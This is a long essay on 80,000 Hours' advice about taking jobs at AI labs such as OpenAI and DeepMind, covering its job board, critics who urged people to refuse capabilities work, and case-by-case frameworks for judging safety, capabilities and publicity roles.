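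Influence was also the main reason for backing non-technical jobs. In *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (2020), 80,000 Hours suggested that people who cared about safety could help a lab recruit like-minded researchers, design ways to consider the social impact of its research, or coordinate safety projects between teams. Jobs in strategy, ethics or communications also seemed promising, as did operations or project management for a safety team. Staff warned that some of these jobs might have only "a veneer of contributing to AI safety". The value of a communications job depends heavily on its details, because the same person can both explain a lab's safety work and promote its latest model. The first survey respondent singled out publicity as one of two jobs likely to be bad.

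### Work that may turn out to help safety

It was sometimes hard to tell safety jobs from non-safety jobs. In 2018 Google's AI division had no team with "AI safety" in its name, as Olsson noted in 80,000 Hours' manual, but its researchers worked on robustness, interpretability and learning from human feedback. Olsson was on a Google Brain team that studied adversarial examples, such as pictures changed so slightly that a person would see no difference, but which can make a program give a completely different label. She told Wiblin and Harris that such mistakes were evidence that the systems were not learning the concepts people hoped they would. She didn't expect anyone to attack a real system by altering every pixel a little, but thought it was a useful toy problem.

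One of 80,000 Hours' respondents argued for spreading people across machine learning. A few years earlier, most people in AI safety had regarded mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and aligning existing models as peripheral. By the time of the survey, many considered both valuable. The respondent expected the same to happen with fields that might look like capabilities work, including security, human-AI interaction and systems that keep learning after training. People who became experts in these fields could later apply their knowledge to safety research.

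Safety-minded people in non-safety jobs could also shape the norms of their fields. The respondent thought that much of the benefit of "AI safety researchers" came from their influence on colleagues and employers rather than their research. If researchers outside safety would eventually have to absorb and apply the key insights, it would help to have people among them who already cared about safety. The respondent also thought that one more person would barely speed up a field of some 6,000 researchers, and that faster progress at that time would do little harm to safety.

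This argument fits someone with a serious research interest in a particular field, and the respondent recommended such work only where there were "other good reasons" for it. The respondent did not want everyone to ignore the distinction between capabilities and safety. In the respondent's view, labs deserved praise for favouring safety work, and large funders should consider which of the two their money would speed up. The reasoning about one person's small effect did not apply to them.

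The cases in which peripheral work became central mostly involve research into how models work or how to control them, so they offer little evidence about an engineer who makes training cheaper. Another respondent, who also thought the "capabilities" label was a poor guide to whether a project was good or bad, drew this distinction. In their view, training a language model to follow instructions makes it more useful but doesn't much improve its underlying understanding of the world, which they considered more dangerous. They thought that making large models more efficient to train does bring AGI closer, and that people should avoid such work unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or came with careful safeguards, even if it would be good for their careers. By this standard, most academic machine learning was fine, but some of the engineering jobs from which people would learn the most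 at a leading lab were not.

### How 80,000 Hours ranked and advertised these jobs

80,000 Hours ranked non-safety jobs at the labs well below safety jobs. Its ten priority paths of 2018 included no general engineering job at a lab. Olsson's manual offered one only as a fallback, and the career review had only two sentences on working on other teams. 80,000 Hours put non-technical jobs at the labs on its secondary list in 2020. It had compiled the list by asking six advisers which careers more people should explore. The list also included information security, with a comment that for many people it might be as promising as the priority paths.

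The job board was less clear about the ranking. It had grown to almost 300 vacancies by November 2019, and people used it to find work that would do good. For example, in *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, Becker (2022) counted 115 openings in April 2022 and treated a listing on the board as enough to make a job "EA-aligned".

Bowerman, who then ran the board, left a comment to correct this. He did not think every job on the board did good directly. In 2022, 80,000 Hours was listing several technical jobs, "such as roles working on AI capabilities and cybersecurity", mainly for the career capital they offered. He wanted people to take these jobs so that they could later do more to make the development of powerful AI go well.

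The job board listed only two of the eleven OpenAI vacancies that Becker found, one for a research engineer and one for a senior research or software engineer. The nine it omitted included jobs for a product manager and a visual designer, but also one for a machine-learning engineer, so staff were not listing every job that taught machine learning.

Users had trouble telling why a job was on the board. One commenter under Becker's post asked 80,000 Hours to label the jobs it valued only for career capital, since readers would otherwise assume that any job at OpenAI was a good way to make AI safer. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, wrote in *The 80k job board has too much variance* that the jobs ranged from some of the best available to a few that were probably harmful, and that readers should take a listing to mean only that at least one member of staff thought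 the job worth publicising. 80,000 Hours pointed to a note at the top of the board explaining that some jobs were there to build career capital, but a regular user replied that he had not noticed it in years.

Staff said they could not label each job. Kush, the board's new product manager, explained that the most valuable jobs were also excellent for career capital, and that a great person could do a lot of good even in a job meant mainly for learning. That is a fair point about many jobs, but Bowerman had named two kinds that he listed primarily for career capital. Labelling those two kinds would have helped, because people who don't know a job is listed for training can't plan to leave once they are trained. By May 2023 users could filter out "career development" roles, according to a later comment under Becker's post. 80,000 Hours now also tells users that a listing endorses the role,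 not the organisation.

### The test for harmful jobs

Todd and MacAskill had already written about the general ethical problem in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. The article is dated June 2017, but it now mentions the December 2022 criminal charges against the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, so it has been edited since.

Their default is that people should not take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. Such a job may violate other people's rights or do hidden damage, for instance to the person's character or to the reputation of a movement they belong to. The benefits are probably smaller than they look, because when an option seems unusually good, people tend to have overestimated its benefits. Even someone who thinks that only consequences matter should allow for the chance of being wrong about that. And a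 less harmful job that is almost as good is often available.

Since every job does some harm, they also give a test for exceptions:

1. If the benefits don't exceed the harms, including the hidden ones, refuse the job.
2. If the benefits are about 100 times the harms, with high confidence, they plausibly outweigh the moral objections. (The figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000, depending on a person's moral views.)
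3. If the ratio is somewhere between 1 and 100, ask whether the job harms people as a means to an end, whether they have not consented, whether it exploits one group and whether it is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it's probably best to refuse.

They add that a much smaller ratio, perhaps two to five, may be enough if the harm is only a side effect.

Todd and MacAskill give the example of someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and donates $50,000 of it to effective charities. They estimate that doing as much good by giving cash to random Americans would take $4 million a year. One rough estimate of the harm done by the work is $70,000 a year. The benefits are therefore over 50 times the harms, but Todd and MacAskill still didn't think this clearly settled the matter.

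Nobody has comparable figures for an engineer at an AI lab, so the job cannot meet the 100-to-1 standard, which requires high confidence. The answers to the third step's questions are mixed. The harm is a side effect, since an engineer who joins to learn would be just as happy if the work made nothing more dangerous. But the people who would die in a catastrophe have not consented to the risk.

Even the lenient ratio is a demanding test for the career-capital argument. Suppose an engineer spends three years improving a lab's models and then has a 30% chance of doing ten years of safety work that would not otherwise have happened. On average, that is three years of safety work for three years of harm, so each year of safety work has to do two to five times as much good as each year at the lab did harm. Someone who expects one engineer to make almost no difference to capabilities will think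 that easy, and may say that the job doesn't cause significant harm in the first place, but someone who thinks the labs are bringing a catastrophe closer, and that good engineers matter to the labs' progress, will not think it easy.

Todd and MacAskill also considered people who join a harmful industry to improve it, such as someone who works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions or develop better welfare standards. They advised being cautious and consulting people with an outside perspective, and they thought a position that did not directly harm the animals was more acceptable. At an AI lab, this reasoning favours a job in safety, policy or perhaps security over one that makes the models more powerful.

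Their list of jobs that probably do too much harm included weapons development and factory farming but not AI labs, and they now refer readers to 80,000 Hours' separate analysis of the labs. Some of their reasons for caution apply only weakly to the labs in this period. For example, they expected skills from a harmful industry to lose value as the industry shrank, but machine learning was growing fast. Other reasons apply fully. They told people to be especially careful when the harmful option would bring them money, influence or status, and a job at a leading lab could offer all three.

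## Why critics told people to stay away from the labs

Some people who feared an AI catastrophe as much as 80,000 Hours did thought its advice on the labs made one more likely. They made four separate claims:

- Work at a lab brings AGI nearer and leaves less time to make it safe.
- Conscientious people do good by refusing such work, because their refusal influences others.
- People who join give a lab a reputation for safety that it may not deserve.
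- Newcomers trust 80,000 Hours, so they assume that any job it advertises is good for the world.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. For example, someone who thinks a single engineer has no effect on when AGI arrives may still object to how 80,000 Hours advertised the engineer's job.

### OpenAI's early critics, 2015–2020

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with a plan to share its research. That month, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, objected to the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He argued that openness would favour the most careless developer, who would take risks that others would not, if AI went through a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump to superhuman ability that Bostrom and others feared. If AI instead improved slowly and was easy to control, he thought openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the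 only advanced system.

Effective altruists became sponsors in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance with one other board member.

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew many people in the field, responded with *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, the lab was dangerous because it gave DeepMind a close rival. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but now each team might skip safety steps for fear that the other would finish first. OpenAI's published results would also help others join the race. Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was not relevant, in which case OpenAI was drawing money and attention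 away from the real problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two similar organisations combined.

Hoffman also worried about careers. He expected that people who heard about AI safety and wanted to help would have trouble finding the groups that worked on it directly, because a lab that mostly made AI more capable would dominate the field's public image.

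He was wrong about which possibility was more likely, since OpenAI's research led to the GPT models and so to today's general-purpose systems. His remaining argument, about the race, depends on whether DeepMind, as part of Google, would have used its lead to slow down.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman also asked what OpenAI stood to gain from the grant, which was only about 3% of the money it eventually expected to have. He concluded that it was gaining "buy-in". A major funder of AI safety had allied itself with the lab, which helped OpenAI present itself as a safety project.

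A respected researcher who takes a job at a lab can have the same effect. Hoffman's former housemate Paul Christiano, whom he considered one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety, was working at OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, a much later essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, Christiano's predictions about AI were proving accurate, and people took this as evidence for OpenAI's overall strategy. The essayist believes that Christiano argued internally against scaling up language models for the sake of safety research, but could find no public criticism of OpenAI by him from those years, so outsiders could not see that he disagreed.

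This argument applies most strongly to people with a reputation. An unknown engineer adds almost nothing to a lab's reputation, although a large safety team might add a lot. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* later used the term "align-washing" for labs that advertise their safety work to avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers. Defenders can reply that a lab with a good safety team deserves some of the credit it gets. The team may also gain some leverage, because the lab loses that credit if they quit. But outsiders learn little from the departures unless the people who leave explain why.

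Public criticism of this kind was rare until ChatGPT came out. In August 2020 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that many effective altruists use, whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk. *What just happened?* describes how its writer discovered years later that they had voted strongly against Shimi's post, probably because they had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. If others felt the same, the lack of objections in those years is poor evidence that people agreed with the advice.

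### The tech-jobs thread, April 2022

The disagreement became public in the comments on Becker's list of 115 "EA-aligned" technology jobs. On 27 April 2022, one commenter wrote that perhaps 20% of them probably did more harm than good. Another guessed that this referred to the non-safety jobs at OpenAI, and thought those jobs were not good "by default" but could be great if the person doing them was careful. Becker had no opinion of his own, but pointed out that 80,000 Hours recommended OpenAI as an organisation.

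Three days later Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went much further and asked people not to do capabilities research, and in particular not to work at labs that were trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. "There are few jobs that cause as much harm," he wrote, adding that the EA community had already done great harm in this area. He doubted that an ordinary engineer would have much success making a lab safer from within, and he had heard only negative things about people in non-safety jobs who tried.

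Asked whether his criticism also applied to the safety teams, Habryka said on 1 May that it didn't apply to DeepMind's. He thought it had been true of some of OpenAI's safety team but not all of it, and he didn't know what the current team was like because most of the earlier one had left for Anthropic. His dispute with 80,000 Hours was mainly over non-safety jobs.

Forum users gave Habryka's first comment 61 points, compared with 101 for Becker's post, so many of them took it seriously. Becker added a note to the post saying that some people considered capabilities work at OpenAI or DeepMind actively harmful. But Habryka hadn't explained how the work caused harm, and nobody posted a link when Becker asked for something to read on the subject. Another commenter had the impression that the best-informed people in AI safety had changed their minds about both labs within a few years. This commenter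 tried to keep up with the field but found the reasons "fairly opaque", including why nearly all of OpenAI's safety team had left.

The thread contains better evidence that 80,000 Hours' endorsement misled people. Even Becker, who had researched his list carefully, had relied on that endorsement to decide which jobs were EA-aligned. The commenter who asked for labels on the job board, michaelchen, pointed to its description of OpenAI as a lab often seen as a leader in developing "beneficial AGI".

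He also asked Bowerman for his view of Habryka's objection. 80,000 Hours' guide to China-related AI careers recommended joining ordinary AI labs and building up safety work there, and michaelchen wanted to know how anyone would turn a company toward safety. Nobody in the thread answered him.

In *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman had made a more general complaint about endorsements. He told a story about a three-year-old whose parents put stickers on a chart when she behaved well. One morning she covered the whole chart herself and expected them to be proud. Hoffman thought effective altruism had likewise begun awarding itself credit instead of earning it.

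The comparison fits 80,000 Hours' scoring system quite well. Staff counted a move into AI strategy research at OpenAI as a 100-point success, years before anyone could know whether it had reduced the risk. An adviser has to estimate the effect of such a job somehow, but a reader who saw 80,000 Hours report a success could easily have mistaken that estimate for a measured result.

Of the four claims, the one about misleading newcomers needs the fewest assumptions. It holds even if the jobs were good, and clearer labels would have largely addressed it. Later critics wanted much more than clearer labels, as the title *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* shows.

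### Whether to shun people who joined

Another critic wanted the movement to put pressure on the people who took the jobs. In a short post on the EA Forum in 2022, a user called Agrippa asked why they kept meeting so many capabilities researchers and "AI salespeople". Agrippa thought effective altruists more or less agreed that such work was the worst thing a person could do, but treated it as normal. Agrippa argued that effective altruists would ostracise a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and asked why they didn't do the same to these people. Agrippa considered 80,000 Hours "somewhat to blame" because, as far as Agrippa knew, it was still promoting ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

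One reply repeated the career-capital argument and added that someone who spent half a career on capabilities and half on safety would probably do much more good than someone who never worked on AI. Agrippa doubted that most people with this plan ever got to the safety half and asked how many did, but nobody in the discussion had a figure.

Another commenter argued that if effective altruists avoided the top labs, less safety-conscious people would take their places, and found this the most convincing of several reasons for working there. Safety-conscious staff had already set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the commenter hoped they would later help coordinate a responsible release of advanced AI. Agrippa agreed that the safety teams were an important test case, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher on the Manhattan Project could have done to lower the risk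 of nuclear war.

The argument that someone less cautious would otherwise take the job is stronger for some jobs than others. Caution matters much more in someone who decides whether a model is safe to release, or who notices a problem and is willing to report it, than in someone who makes the training code run faster, because a careless engineer and a worried one would write much the same code. The argument is therefore a good defence of working in safety or senior management, but a weak defence of taking the ordinary OpenAI jobs that Agrippa was complaining about.

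Several people thought ostracism would backfire, because the safety community was much smaller than the capabilities community and capabilities researchers who felt shunned might turn against alignment work altogether. Earlier comments on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* offered some evidence for this worry. One commenter said that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as uneducated cranks. An anonymous programmer said death threats from LessWrong users had put them off the whole subject, but declined to give evidence of the threats when challenged.

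Agrippa replied that the size of the outside world didn't matter, because effective altruists care what other effective altruists think of them. Agrippa was vegan partly because of social pressure from people they admired, and thought pressure could also work on careers. This is plausible for people who had come to AI through effective altruism, who were also the most likely to follow 80,000 Hours' advice. But these were the cautious staff the other side wanted to keep in the labs, and if the pressure worked, they would be the first to leave.

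Agrippa also suggested, more mildly, that people who took capabilities jobs could make specific promises before the movement gave them the benefit of the doubt. Members of Agrippa's cryptocurrency venture group had made a similar promise, each committing to give away everything they made beyond $2 million after tax. Agrippa did not know what the promises should be for capabilities jobs, but a date for moving to safety work would be an obvious one. Supporters of these jobs had admitted that people get comfortable and stay, and a set date would also address that.

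Agrippa's post overstated the opposition to capabilities work by describing it as close to a consensus. Later in the discussion, Agrippa claimed only that at least 20% of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible. One commenter disagreed with shunning capabilities researchers but resolved to tell them that their work was very harmful, while staying on friendly terms with them. Four years later, one of Agrippa's opponents conceded that Agrippa had been closer to the truth.

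### Oil companies and environmentalists

Alexander made the best-known analogy for this complaint in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (August 2022). He imagined a world in which people at Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to the same community and went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with two of the largest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies.

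In Alexander's account, people who worried about AI had helped create the AI labs. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to protect the world from AI, and Anthropic's founders had been safety researchers at OpenAI. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, most of it from effective altruists and the related rationalist community.

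Many readers had asked Alexander why the movement didn't treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, for instance by lobbying for heavy regulation or at least showing disapproval of friends who went into capabilities research. Among his reasons was that a campaign to shame the labs would do most damage to the ones that responded to criticism, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead might then pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

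Alexander called the case for turning against the labs "pretty slim, actually", partly because the movement would lose the benefits of what he described as an alliance. The labs funded their safety teams well, gave them access to the latest models, and were willing to discuss common rules on publishing dangerous results. Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it got close to superintelligence. AI safety also needed to recruit AI researchers, who might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if the movement turned against the labs.

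He admitted that the dates were made up. If the choice was between OpenAI in 2030 and Facebook in 2060, he wrote, the extra thirty years might be long enough for a revolution in alignment research. So the argument depends on how much time a slowdown would add and how much safer the leading labs were than their slower competitors.

Most of his reasons also concern a public campaign rather than an individual's choice of job. An engineer who quietly turns down a job at OpenAI does not put Facebook in the lead or damage anyone's relations with the labs. The essay therefore answers Agrippa's proposal better than it answers Habryka's request.

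People nevertheless began to cite Alexander as an authority against slowing AI down. In March 2023, he asked them to stop in a note on the essay, which is also titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. He said he was not against slowing AI and had only meant to describe the state of the discussion. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, discussed his reasons one by one in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought the people around her had been wrong to show so little interest in slowing AI down.

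### The case for refusing

Three of the eleven respondents to 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey argued at length against capabilities work. Their view seems to have been common by then, because another respondent, who disagreed with it, described the advice to work only on "purer" kinds of safety as a common message.

One of the three argued that capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that slowing capabilities or speeding up alignment by any amount was valuable. The field was small and a few people did much of the work, so the choices of very talented people mattered most. On this argument, a talented person who chose safety over capabilities would have twice the impact, because they would leave more time for safety work and also do some of it. The doubling is exact only if a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good, and it applies only to someone who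 would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

This respondent advised people to look at the team and the type of work rather than boycott whole labs. Some organisations with bad reputations had teams that cared about alignment, and some that talked constantly about safety had large teams working to speed up capabilities. But the respondent called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI on the grounds that better models would help safety research, or that the most safety-minded lab should get to AGI first. The first argument was close to the reason Amodei had given in 2017 for doing safety work at a leading lab.

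A second respondent used an example to explain why time matters even if AGI itself would help with alignment. Suppose humanity survives for five years after inventing AGI before someone destroys everything with it, and one of the problems to be solved takes 20 years of work without AGI or 10 years with it. If progress is steady, the five years after AGI are enough to solve half the problem. The other half takes ten years of work beforehand, and each year that AGI arrives sooner than that leaves another twentieth of the problem unsolved.

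The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If an AGI made the work 20 times as fast instead of twice as fast, one year would be enough and the time beforehand would hardly matter. Much of the disagreement between this respondent and people at the labs is about that ratio. The respondent thought that some problems would have to be solved one step after another and that more capable systems wouldn't remove all of them. Someone who expects most useful safety research to be experiments on advanced models will think the early years are much less valuable.

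The same respondent also argued that if "all the conscientious people" refused capabilities jobs until there was a better plan for alignment, their refusal would improve the culture, and that people who take those jobs weaken this effect. But refusal can influence others only if they notice it. A lab won't know about a graduate who never applies, though a famous researcher who publicly turns down an offer might make its staff think. As with the argument about legitimacy, the effect depends on how well known the person is, unless many people refuse together.

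Refusing to work at the labs also risks leaving them to people who don't care. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a later attack on such refusals, argued that nearly all forms of individual withdrawal were "highly counterproductive". It mocked the hope that everyone worried about AI would leave the field to people who weren't. The survey respondent had admitted that many capabilities researchers would carry on whatever happened in alignment, but still thought the harm of bringing AGI closer far outweighed anything a worried employee could learn or any influence they could have on colleagues.

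The third respondent objected mainly to publicity. The respondent argued that because there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, it was unacceptable to publish advances, release models or code, or make AI companies look so profitable that others would start their own. The respondent's summary was "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The respondent thought people could take a job at a company that did none of these things and did not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, ideally after getting a clear statement that its research would always stay closed. People who couldn't find such a company should, on this view, not work.

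The second respondent allowed a similar exception for a team that focused on alignment, kept its results private and could recognise when a system was too dangerous to use. The respondent warned that most teams that promised to go private when it mattered would keep publishing until it was too late. These conditions would have ruled out OpenAI's engineering jobs and also the publication of much safety research, such as the work on learning from human feedback.

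### Critics who reject the premise

All these critics believed that AGI might destroy humanity, and most also hoped that a safe version would transform the world for the better. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argued that safety and capabilities researchers get on so well because both want a technological utopia and think AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. The reply compared safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines, and said it was no surprise when one of them joined or founded an AI company. It called for an equivalent of people who work on solar or nuclear power. They would try to cure diseases or produce abundant energy directly, and would reject the idea that anyone had to build AGI first.

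Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the end of 2020, criticised effective altruism's influence on AI in an article for *Wired* in late 2022. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The other speaker in the discussion traced connections between the groups involved. Bostrom, for instance, helped found longtermism, the view that the long-run future should be a leading moral priority, and his Oxford institute shared an office for years with the main effective-altruist organisation.

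Habryka could approve of a safety job at DeepMind because he thought it might prevent a catastrophe. Critics who reject the goal of building AGI, and distrust the movement that made its safety a cause, have no reason to make that exception, so they object to 80,000 Hours' advice whichever team it sends people to. In their view, a safety researcher at a lab still helps the project along, and uses talent and money that could have gone to addressing harms AI is already doing. Better labels on the job board would not meet this objection, nor would proof that one more engineer has no effect on when AGI arrives.

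The likelihood that advanced AI will kill everyone, however, doesn't depend on who first warned of it or what else they believed. The history of the idea is more relevant to whose interests the field serves, and to whether a small group of like-minded people should have advised graduates on it. 80,000 Hours' early advice did come from a very small circle.

Other critics attacked effective altruism without focusing on AI. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) called even the movement's name self-righteous, because it implied that everyone else was ineffective or selfish, and argued that effective altruist philosophy had nothing to offer movements for global justice. A reader who agreed would have no reason to consult 80,000 Hours about any job, including one at an AI lab.

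## How the advice became conditional

Several of the people 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2022 thought people should judge each job separately rather than recommend or reject the labs as a whole. In their view, the answer depends on the work, the team, how responsible the lab is, and whether the person can keep thinking independently there. A lab could therefore have both a good security job and a harmful communications job, and a job that suits one applicant could be a mistake for another.

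80,000 Hours had mostly adopted this position by the end of 2022 and stated it explicitly in reviews of lab jobs in 2023 and 2024.

### From whole labs to particular teams

In 2017 Wiblin recommended DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI without saying which jobs he meant. Brundage's guide to AI policy careers, written the same year, now has a much narrower endorsement. In it, 80,000 Hours says it is "only confident" about DeepMind jobs in safety, ethics, policy and security, and OpenAI's policy, safety and security teams.

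The page cannot be used to date the change in the advice, because its text was written at different times. According to one sentence, OpenAI did not exist two years earlier, so that sentence must come from 2017. But the list that contains the caveats also has an entry for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which took that name after 2017, so staff have edited the list since. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, its 2026 job-board page for the company, has almost the same sentence about being "only confident" in certain roles, which is consistent with a late date for the caveats but does not prove one. Google Brain's entry has no caveat, although most jobs there were in general machine-learning research, so whoever wrote the other entries' caveats was not applying one rule to every lab.

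80,000 Hours was less strict than this in practice in April 2022, when Bowerman explained that its job board included some capabilities jobs because they offered career capital.

Hilton's long profile of AI risk came out that August. In introducing the survey, 80,000 Hours wrote that preventing an AI catastrophe might be the world's most pressing problem. But staff said that whether people should take jobs that also advance AI capabilities was a hard question, and that reasonable people disagreed. They referred readers to the profile and to an article on how people trying to do good accidentally make things worse.

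### Work that is partly capabilities

One respondent to the survey objected to the common advice that effective altruists should stick to the purest kinds of safety work, and gave amplification as an example. In this method, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model, each working on part of it. Developers then train a new model to give answers of the same quality by itself, and repeat the process with that model. The method is meant to let people keep supervising AI when tasks become too hard for anyone to check unaided. But if it works, each round also produces a more capable model, so nobody can do the safety work without also advancing capabilities.

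The respondent tentatively thought this kind of work was worth pursuing on balance, because a complete solution to the safety problem would have to include it. If everyone who worried about AI avoided the work, it would be left to people who worried less.

Another respondent, in a one-sentence reply, thought that AGI was close and that the world was "racing to the precipice". They thought people should by default be sceptical of research that advances capabilities, but that some of it was still worth doing if it brought a big benefit of another kind. This default puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the job, and a general hope of learning something useful would probably not meet it.

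### Six questions about a job

The respondent who gave the most detailed reply thought the simple argument, that capabilities work is bad because it brings AGI closer, was right on average but too crude to be very useful. Capabilities work can do good and harm in several ways, and the respondent listed six questions to ask about it.

The first was how directly the work brings AGI nearer. The respondent was most worried about "AGI-bottleneck" work, which removes an obstacle to AGI. Most of this work lowers the cost of training large models that understand the world, through better model designs, better training procedures, less precise but faster arithmetic, or better hardware. Such work matters less if it suits only today's models and chips, or if other people are about to do it anyway.

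People should then ask how others will react. An impressive result can lead other companies to work on the same bottlenecks or to spend more on training large models, and this may matter more than the result itself. It can also lead people to work on alignment, depending partly on how the researchers present it.

The respondent thought takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI improves around the time of AGI, could be a reason to do capabilities work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies would eventually be willing to spend $10 billion on training a model. If they are still spending $10 million when AGI comes within reach, they can quickly increase their spending a thousandfold, but if they are already spending $1 billion, they can only increase it tenfold. The respondent called this unused room for growth a "spending overhang". Using some of it early could give the world longer with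 systems that are almost AGI, when people would pay more attention to alignment, could test their ideas on realistic models, and would have time to adapt laws and institutions. The respondent saw limits to this argument, because spending more now probably also involves some bottleneck work, a lot of alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and the alignment field is growing anyway.

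The respondent next considered misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and thought it came mainly from models' growing understanding of the world. Work that only makes models more useful can even reduce this danger by helping people do alignment research, build other safeguards, or compete with a misaligned system. The respondent also mentioned the risk of people misusing AI, but noted that it is generally thought less likely to threaten humanity's survival.

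The fifth question was whether the work makes new alignment research possible. In debate, for example, AI models argue with each other to help a person judge an answer, so the method needs models that can argue well. More capable models may also be needed to study inner misalignment, in which a model learns a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach, though experts disagree about how long before AGI such study could be useful. Capable models might also do some of the research themselves. Much bottleneck work has benefits of this kind, so the same project can look bad on the first question and good on this one. Theoretical research and interpretability gain much less from better models.

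Finally, the respondent asked who would use and see the results. A lab can sometimes prevent most of the harm by keeping a method secret. But secrecy can fail, and it also keeps the method from outside researchers who might have used it for alignment.

The respondent did not say how to weigh the answers against each other. They thought published bottleneck work was probably harmful overall, but that this depended on difficult judgements, such as how much experiments on real models contribute to alignment compared with theory. They still advised people to avoid most bottleneck work, and to talk to others before starting an alignment project that might also remove a bottleneck. They expected most of these conversations to end in a decision to go ahead, because one project that isn't trying to speed up AI adds little to the many that are.

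The respondent saw less need to worry about work only loosely connected to AGI, such as applying machine learning to a practical problem, because its effects on that problem and on the person's skills probably matter more than its effect on AGI. The respondent advised students to choose the project that would teach them the most, since few student projects end up mattering.

### Staying the same person

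Another respondent gave six considerations, thought they were similarly important, and concluded that nobody should be confident of the answer. Two were that worried people who took lab jobs could learn skills that would improve their later work on the risk, and could help build support for safety inside the lab. The other four were about the effects of AGI coming sooner. There would be less time for alignment and governance work, and less time for careful people to reach influential posts. But fewer organisations would be building AGI at the critical moment, which the respondent thought was good. There would also be less time for relations between countries to change, which could help or hurt.

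If one employee barely affects when AGI arrives, the considerations about timing all matter little. The skills that employee gains are still valuable, but only if they keep caring about the risk. This helps explain why the respondent's main advice was not to underestimate value drift. The respondent would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends with AI researchers, came to admire the systems, and ended up agreeing that the risk was overblown. That person might never have heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

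The respondent's conditions for learning at a lab, keeping worried friends and following new work on the risk, are easy to promise and then neglect. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd suggested two ways to make them harder to drop. One was to have close friends who will tell you when you are fooling yourself, since most people will just go along with you. The other was to write down in advance what you would do if the company did certain things, and give those friends a copy. He warned that standards otherwise slip gradually and that people become more like their colleagues, so choosing a good workplace is safer than counting on resisting the influence of a bad one.

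Someone can also change their mind for good reasons. Writing down what they believe when they join, and what evidence would change their mind, would help them judge later whether their reasons were good.

### Three invented jobs

Suppose a leading lab has three vacancies. The first is for a researcher to make training more efficient, the second for an engineer to build interpretability tools, and the third for a publicist to promote the lab and its models. The six questions give roughly these answers:

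| Question | Training-efficiency researcher | Interpretability engineer | Publicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bring AGI nearer directly? | Yes, more than most jobs | A little, if the findings suggest ways to improve models | No |
| How will others react? | They may copy the method | Some may take up interpretability | They may invest more in AI, which is probably the job's main effect |
| What does it do to takeoff speed? | Unclear | Little | May use up some of the spending overhang |
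| What does it do to misalignment? | Probably makes it worse, by improving models' understanding of the world | Reduces it if the tools work | Little |
| Does it help alignment research? | Yes, by providing stronger models to study | Yes, directly | Only if it attracts people or money to alignment |
| Can secrecy limit the harm? | Partly | Little need for it | No |

The efficiency researcher's job is the hardest of the three to judge. If the researcher cuts the computing power needed for a training run by 20%, the lab can train its next model as if it had 25% more computing power, whether or not it publishes the method. The respondent with the six questions would refuse the job unless the work had a clear benefit for alignment or came with careful safeguards. The respondent who worried about value drift might tell a junior person to accept, as long as they kept up with worried friends and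 new research. Those precautions protect what the researcher might do later, but they don't change the effect of the work in the meantime. Two people who judge jobs case by case can therefore disagree about this one.

The interpretability job looks good on nearly every question, and keeping up with safety research would be part of the work. But the engineer should ask whether the job has to be at a lab, since much interpretability research can use less capable models that are available elsewhere. One respondent thought the line between safety and capabilities was usually too blurred to guide decisions, and also warned that a pure gain in safety can be dangerous because it might hide evidence of a later problem or encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky. An interpretability tool that finds nothing wrong could have either effect.

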